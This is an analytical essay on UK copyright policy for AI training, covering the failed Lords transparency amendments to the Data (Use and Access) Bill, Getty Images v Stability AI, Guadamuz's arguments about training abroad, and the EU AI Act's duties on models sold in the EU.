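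The committee also quoted a TechnoLlama post of 30 July 2025, in which Guadamuz wrote that after cleaning, works are "no longer recognisable in their original format". He thought this made it harder to argue that a developer had infringed copyright in an individual work. The committee accepted that the processed data might be unrecognisable, but still asked whether the developer had a licence or an exception for the copying, and whether the material came from a lawful source. Cleaning doesn't resolve either question, because the developer has to copy the work first.

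On 18 March the government announced that it no longer preferred option 3. Creators had said that opting out would be impractical, and many technology companies had said that too many owners would opt out. The government also had too little evidence about the effects of reform, and wanted to see how courts in the EU and the United States would rule. It decided not to pursue option 2 "at this time" either.

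The government discussed a narrower exception for purposes such as scientific research or online safety. This could cover commercial research, which section 29A does not, but it would probably not cover training general-purpose models or generators that compete with artists. It would therefore be narrower than the EU-style exception that Guadamuz regarded as the minimum. The government wanted more evidence before deciding on it and promised a full impact assessment with any future legislation.

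The committee had asked ministers to rule out an exception with an opt-out, but ministers did not go that far in the March report. Parliament published the *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026) on 15 May. As of December 2026, the UK still has no copyright exception for commercial text and data mining.

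## The Data Bill, transparency and training abroad

While the government was still consulting on a new exception, members of the House of Lords tried to make the existing law easier to enforce. Between January and June 2025, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and digital rights campaigner, proposed four versions of a transparency requirement that would have made AI developers disclose which works they used in training or how they obtained them. She proposed them as amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mainly with other subjects, such as digital identity checks and smart data schemes. The Bill did not contain a copyright exception, although *British government under fire from hundreds of artists* (2025), an AFP story published in Fortune, said that it did.

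### What the Kidron amendments required

Peers passed the January version by 145 votes to 126, according to Morningstar's *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI* (2025). It covered web crawlers and general-purpose AI models with UK links, meaning services that had a significant number of UK users or were aimed at the UK market. HSF Kramer's *Data (Use and Access) Bill amendments could require transparency from webcrawlers* (2025) explains that operators would have had to comply with UK copyright law wherever they did the copying. This would have applied to a company that trained a model in California and sold it in Britain.

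Operators would also have had to disclose the web addresses they had crawled, how they had obtained their data, and enough information to identify individual works, with monthly updates. They would have had to use separate crawlers for search and for AI training, so that a website owner could refuse AI training without disappearing from search results. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, would have enforced these duties. In its *Response to the Data (Use and Access) Bill Committee's Call for Evidence*, the News Media Association, which represents news publishers, urged a Commons committee to keep the clauses, but the government removed them.

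On 12 May peers backed a new version, Amendment 49B, which focused on disclosure. The Earl of Dundee supported it because it would let copyright holders find out when and from where developers had taken their work, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). Two days later MPs rejected it by 297 votes to 168, according to Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025). PYMNTS reported that 106 Labour MPs did not vote, although MPs miss votes for many reasons besides disagreement.

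The government formally objected on the grounds of "financial privilege", the Commons' right to have the final say on public spending, because a new disclosure regime would have needed public money. MPs could still accept the amendment, and the chair told them that if they did, the Commons would waive its privilege in the usual way, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*. But the objection made it harder for the unelected House of Lords to insist on the same text.

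Kidron therefore tied the next version, Amendment 49D, to a report on AI and copyright that the Bill already required from the government. Ministers would have had to make transparency regulations within six months of publishing that report. Complete Music Update (2025) explained this mainly as a response to the objection about costs. Peers passed 49D on 19 May by 287 votes to 118, according to Global Legal Post's *House of Lords demands more protection for copyright holders against AI*. The Commons chair ruled that it engaged financial privilege too. MPs rejected it on 22 May by 195 votes to 124, according to Beyond the Vote's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2025).

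By June, Kidron was asking only for a draft bill. Amendment 49F would have given the government three months after publishing its report to estimate the scale of copyright infringement in AI training, in the UK and overseas, and to publish draft legislation on transparency. The draft would have had to cover which works a developer had used, how it had accessed them, which third parties had supplied them, and enforcement. It could have set lighter duties for small companies. Kidron called the amendment a "just in case" and said she would have preferred 49D, according to Parallel Parliament's record of 2 June.

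In the same debate the minister, Baroness Jones, offered three concessions. The government would publish its report and an economic impact assessment within nine months of the Bill becoming law, instead of 12. The report would also cover enforcement and training outside the UK, and Parliament would get a progress report if the work took longer than six months. Kidron welcomed the concessions but said they did "not add up to a real change". MPs rejected 49F on 3 June by 317 votes to 185, according to Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025). The next day Kidron asked peers to insist on it, but the Lords gave way on 11 June, as Harbottle & Lewis reported.

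Sections 135 and 136 of the Act require the government to report, according to Reed Smith's *UK Copyright and AI Report*. The government met this duty on 18 March 2026 by publishing the reports in which it dropped its preference for option 3. The Act does not require any developer to disclose anything.

### Arguments over disclosure

Kidron argued that copyright law did not need to change, but that owners needed transparency to enforce it. BCLP's *AI and copyright* quotes her as saying that "what you cannot see you cannot enforce". An illustrator who suspects that a company has trained a model on her drawings usually has no way to check. Kidron also told peers that many freelancers in the creative industries rely on royalties in place of sick pay, holiday pay and pensions. She said that free copying by large technology companies harms British AI start-ups as well as artists.

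techUK, a trade association for technology companies, replied that this was "not a copyright bill" and that the government needed time to consider the responses to its consultation. Jones made the same argument in the Lords. She asked what peers would say to the 11,500 people who had responded if Parliament had already written the outcome into law. Some MPs also feared that disclosure would burden developers and expose their proprietary data sources, according to Jackson (2025), in *UK Creatives Should Back AI Training at Home, Says Law Professor*.

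The burden would have been heaviest under the January text, since a developer that copies billions of pages would have had to account for them and update the record every month. The burden is a poor objection to 49D, which left the details to ministers, or to 49F, which imposed no duty on developers. Under both, ministers would also have acted only after the government's report, but they would have had to produce a transparency law, or a draft of one, whatever the report found. Since option 3 already included transparency measures, the government and Kidron disagreed mainly about when Parliament should decide, and less about whether developers should disclose their data.

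In *Copyright and AI training data* (2025), Buick argued that transparency requirements alone cannot solve the problem of unlicensed training. A copyright owner who learns that a model was trained on her work still needs a country whose law makes the copying unlawful and a court that can hear her claim.

### What Guadamuz signed

On 12 May 2025, the day peers voted on 49B, the Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank, published its *Open letter on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) to Peter Kyle, the technology secretary. Guadamuz is one of the 21 listed signatories, who are mostly founders of and investors in AI companies.

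The letter's signatories asked Kyle to urge MPs and peers to reject the Lords' copyright amendments, which they called "a serious threat to the UK's potential to lead in AI". Their main complaint was that peers had proposed the amendments before the government could review the consultation responses. They thought "hurried decision making" would not produce a lasting solution, and wanted "workable proposals that stand up to scrutiny".

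By signing the letter, Guadamuz publicly opposed the amendments as they stood in mid-May. His signature does not show that he opposed transparency requirements in general, because the letter did not object to them in principle. In his July article on TechnoLlama, which does not mention the Bill, he listed such requirements among the issues that the consultation had "rightly identified". The letter also came before amendments 49D and 49F, which met part of its complaint by waiting for the government's report.

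### Why the place of training matters

In July Guadamuz also wrote that tightening UK law would "not stop AI models from being trained on UK-created content". Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs only acts done in that country. Developers already train models on British works in places where the law permits it or where the courts have not yet decided. If Parliament tightened the law, developers would train elsewhere, and British companies that could not move would fall behind. The argument applies to any British rule on training, including Kidron's.

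The first half of the argument is sound. A ban on copying in Britain does not prevent copying in Virginia. British copyright owners can sue abroad, as Guadamuz acknowledged, and they might win. On 29 September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a ruling for Thomson Reuters against a former rival in legal research, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). But a freelance illustrator in Leeds probably can't afford an American lawsuit.

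Guadamuz's explanation of why companies train abroad is weaker. He told Jackson that "no commercial training is taking place in the UK" because of its copyright rules. But companies do fine-tune models there. Copyright also may not be the only reason frontier training happens elsewhere, so changing the law might not bring it back.

Kidron's January text was an attempt to get round territoriality. In her *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, she explained that the text kept the duty on AI companies to seek a licence and applied it to every general-purpose model linked to the UK. Because the duty depended on where a developer had customers, a developer could have escaped it only by giving up its UK customers, not by moving its training abroad.

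Guadamuz wrote that if UK law became much stricter than other countries', some developers might hesitate to offer their tools in Britain for fear of long and expensive lawsuits, and the country could become "a digital island". He gave no example of a company that had left a market over copyright. The risk would depend on how much the British market was worth to a developer compared with the cost and difficulty of licensing.

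### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a stock photography company, sued Stability AI in the High Court in 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. Stability, a British company, accepted that its training data included some of Getty's images, but it had trained the early versions of the model on Amazon's cloud computers outside the UK.

Getty claimed that Stability infringed its copyright by copying the images during training. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that the training took place abroad, and it dropped the claim shortly before closing submissions, according to the University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026). Getty also dropped its copyright claims over the model's pictures after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

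Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in the High Court case *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) on 4 November 2025. She wrote that Getty might be able to sue over training in the country where Stability did it, but that "there is no basis for that case in this jurisdiction" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). She did not decide whether training without a licence infringes UK copyright, and she had the court's order record that she had not, according to Montagnon in *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

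With its remaining copyright claim, Getty tried to bring foreign training within reach of a British court. UK law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", and this can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model itself was such an article. According to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025), if Getty had won, every generative model trained on unlicensed works could have become an infringing copy when someone downloaded it in the UK.

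The judge accepted that an article could be electronic, but held that a model which had never stored or reproduced Getty's works was not a copy of them. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a TechnoLlama post on the ruling, Guadamuz agreed "completely" and pointed to the expert evidence on size. The LAION-5B collection, from which Stability took its training images, is about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights of an early version of the model are 3.44 gigabytes. The model therefore cannot contain all the pictures, though it could have memorised a few. Getty did not claim that the model had memorised any of the works in the case, so an owner with evidence of memorisation might get a different result.

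Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim, because older versions of the model had produced pictures with imitations of its watermarks.

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She said the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons. The appeal does not revive the claim about training, but a win for Getty would weaken Guadamuz's argument considerably, because a developer that trained a model abroad could still infringe copyright by bringing it to Britain. A win might matter less for models that stay on a foreign server and that British users reach through a website.

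According to Pinsent Masons, Getty called for stronger transparency rules after the High Court ruling, saying that even a company with its resources found it hard to protect its work without them. Disclosure might have saved Getty time and money, but it would not have made its main claim succeed, because Stability had already accepted that some of Getty's pictures were in the training data, and Getty could not sue in London over copying done elsewhere.

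### Would training at home pay British authors?

Guadamuz found it "extremely ironic" that stricter law had left British copyright owners with less protection. He argued that developers avoid training in the UK because it has no copyright exception for commercial training, so owners cannot sue them there for copying. In his view, a wider exception would bring training to the UK and make developers subject to British courts. He added that activists would probably not see this as an option.

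He had made a similar case to Jackson in October 2025, saying that British copyright holders should support a change in the law because training in the UK would "open the door to compensation agreements" and let them opt out. As things stood, most British authors would not benefit from deals like Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had used to train its Claude models, because such deals required a US copyright registration.

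An exception, however, removes the need to pay for most of the works it covers. Suppose a developer moves its training to London after Parliament adopts option 3, and copies the drawings of two illustrators. The first has not opted out. She had no claim in the UK before the reform because the copying took place abroad, and she has none afterwards because the copying is lawful. The second has opted out, so the developer needs her permission, and she can ask for a fee or sue if the developer ignores her.

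Even the second illustrator may not be paid. A UK opt-out would not bind a developer in a country that does not recognise it, so a developer could train in London on works whose owners had not opted out and train on her drawings in the United States. It could also leave her drawings out altogether. She would be paid only if the developer wanted her work, chose to use it in Britain and found a licence cheaper than doing without it.

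The Anthropic settlement is not a good model for the payments Guadamuz has in mind either. According to Jackson, the judge had accepted that training on the books was lawful, but not that Anthropic could download pirated copies. Anthropic paid authors because of the piracy. A UK exception limited to lawfully accessed works would allow similar claims, but only against developers who downloaded pirated books in Britain.

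Guadamuz can still fairly reply that the current law gives British authors a broad right to refuse commercial training, but they can't use it at home against a company that trains abroad. A narrower right might be worth more if it applied to companies that trained in the UK. News publishers and picture agencies would be most likely to benefit, because opting out is easier for them than for freelancers. But nobody would gain unless the exception brought training to Britain, and the evidence that it would is weak.

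### Duties on models sold in the EU

The EU has tried to deal with foreign training by regulating the sale of models. Article 53 of its AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the copyright directive, and to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that, under a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble), the policy should also cover training done outside the EU. Freshfields describes the aim as preventing a "race to the bottom", in which developers train wherever copyright law is weakest and then sell everywhere.

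This could make an illustrator's opt-out useful against a developer in California that wants European customers. But a duty to have a policy is not a copyright claim, and the legal basis for extending that duty abroad is disputed. Copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais examined the conflict with territoriality in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025). MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) summarized his analysis as a warning of a "legally fraught and unenforceable gap" between the AI Act and copyright law. He suggested deleting the recital as one solution.

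Kidron's January text went further than the EU's rules because it would have applied copyright law to training abroad and required much more detailed disclosure. Her later versions were closer to the EU's summary requirement because they dealt with disclosure and did not extend copyright law to training abroad.

Guadamuz's proposal also leaves out part of the EU's approach. He wanted the UK to match Article 4 and wrote in July that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models "cements" the opt-out, but he did not discuss the attempt to extend the opt-out to training abroad. If the UK adopted the exception without a similar duty on models sold in Britain, developers would get the same permission to copy as in the EU, but British authors' opt-outs would not cover training abroad.
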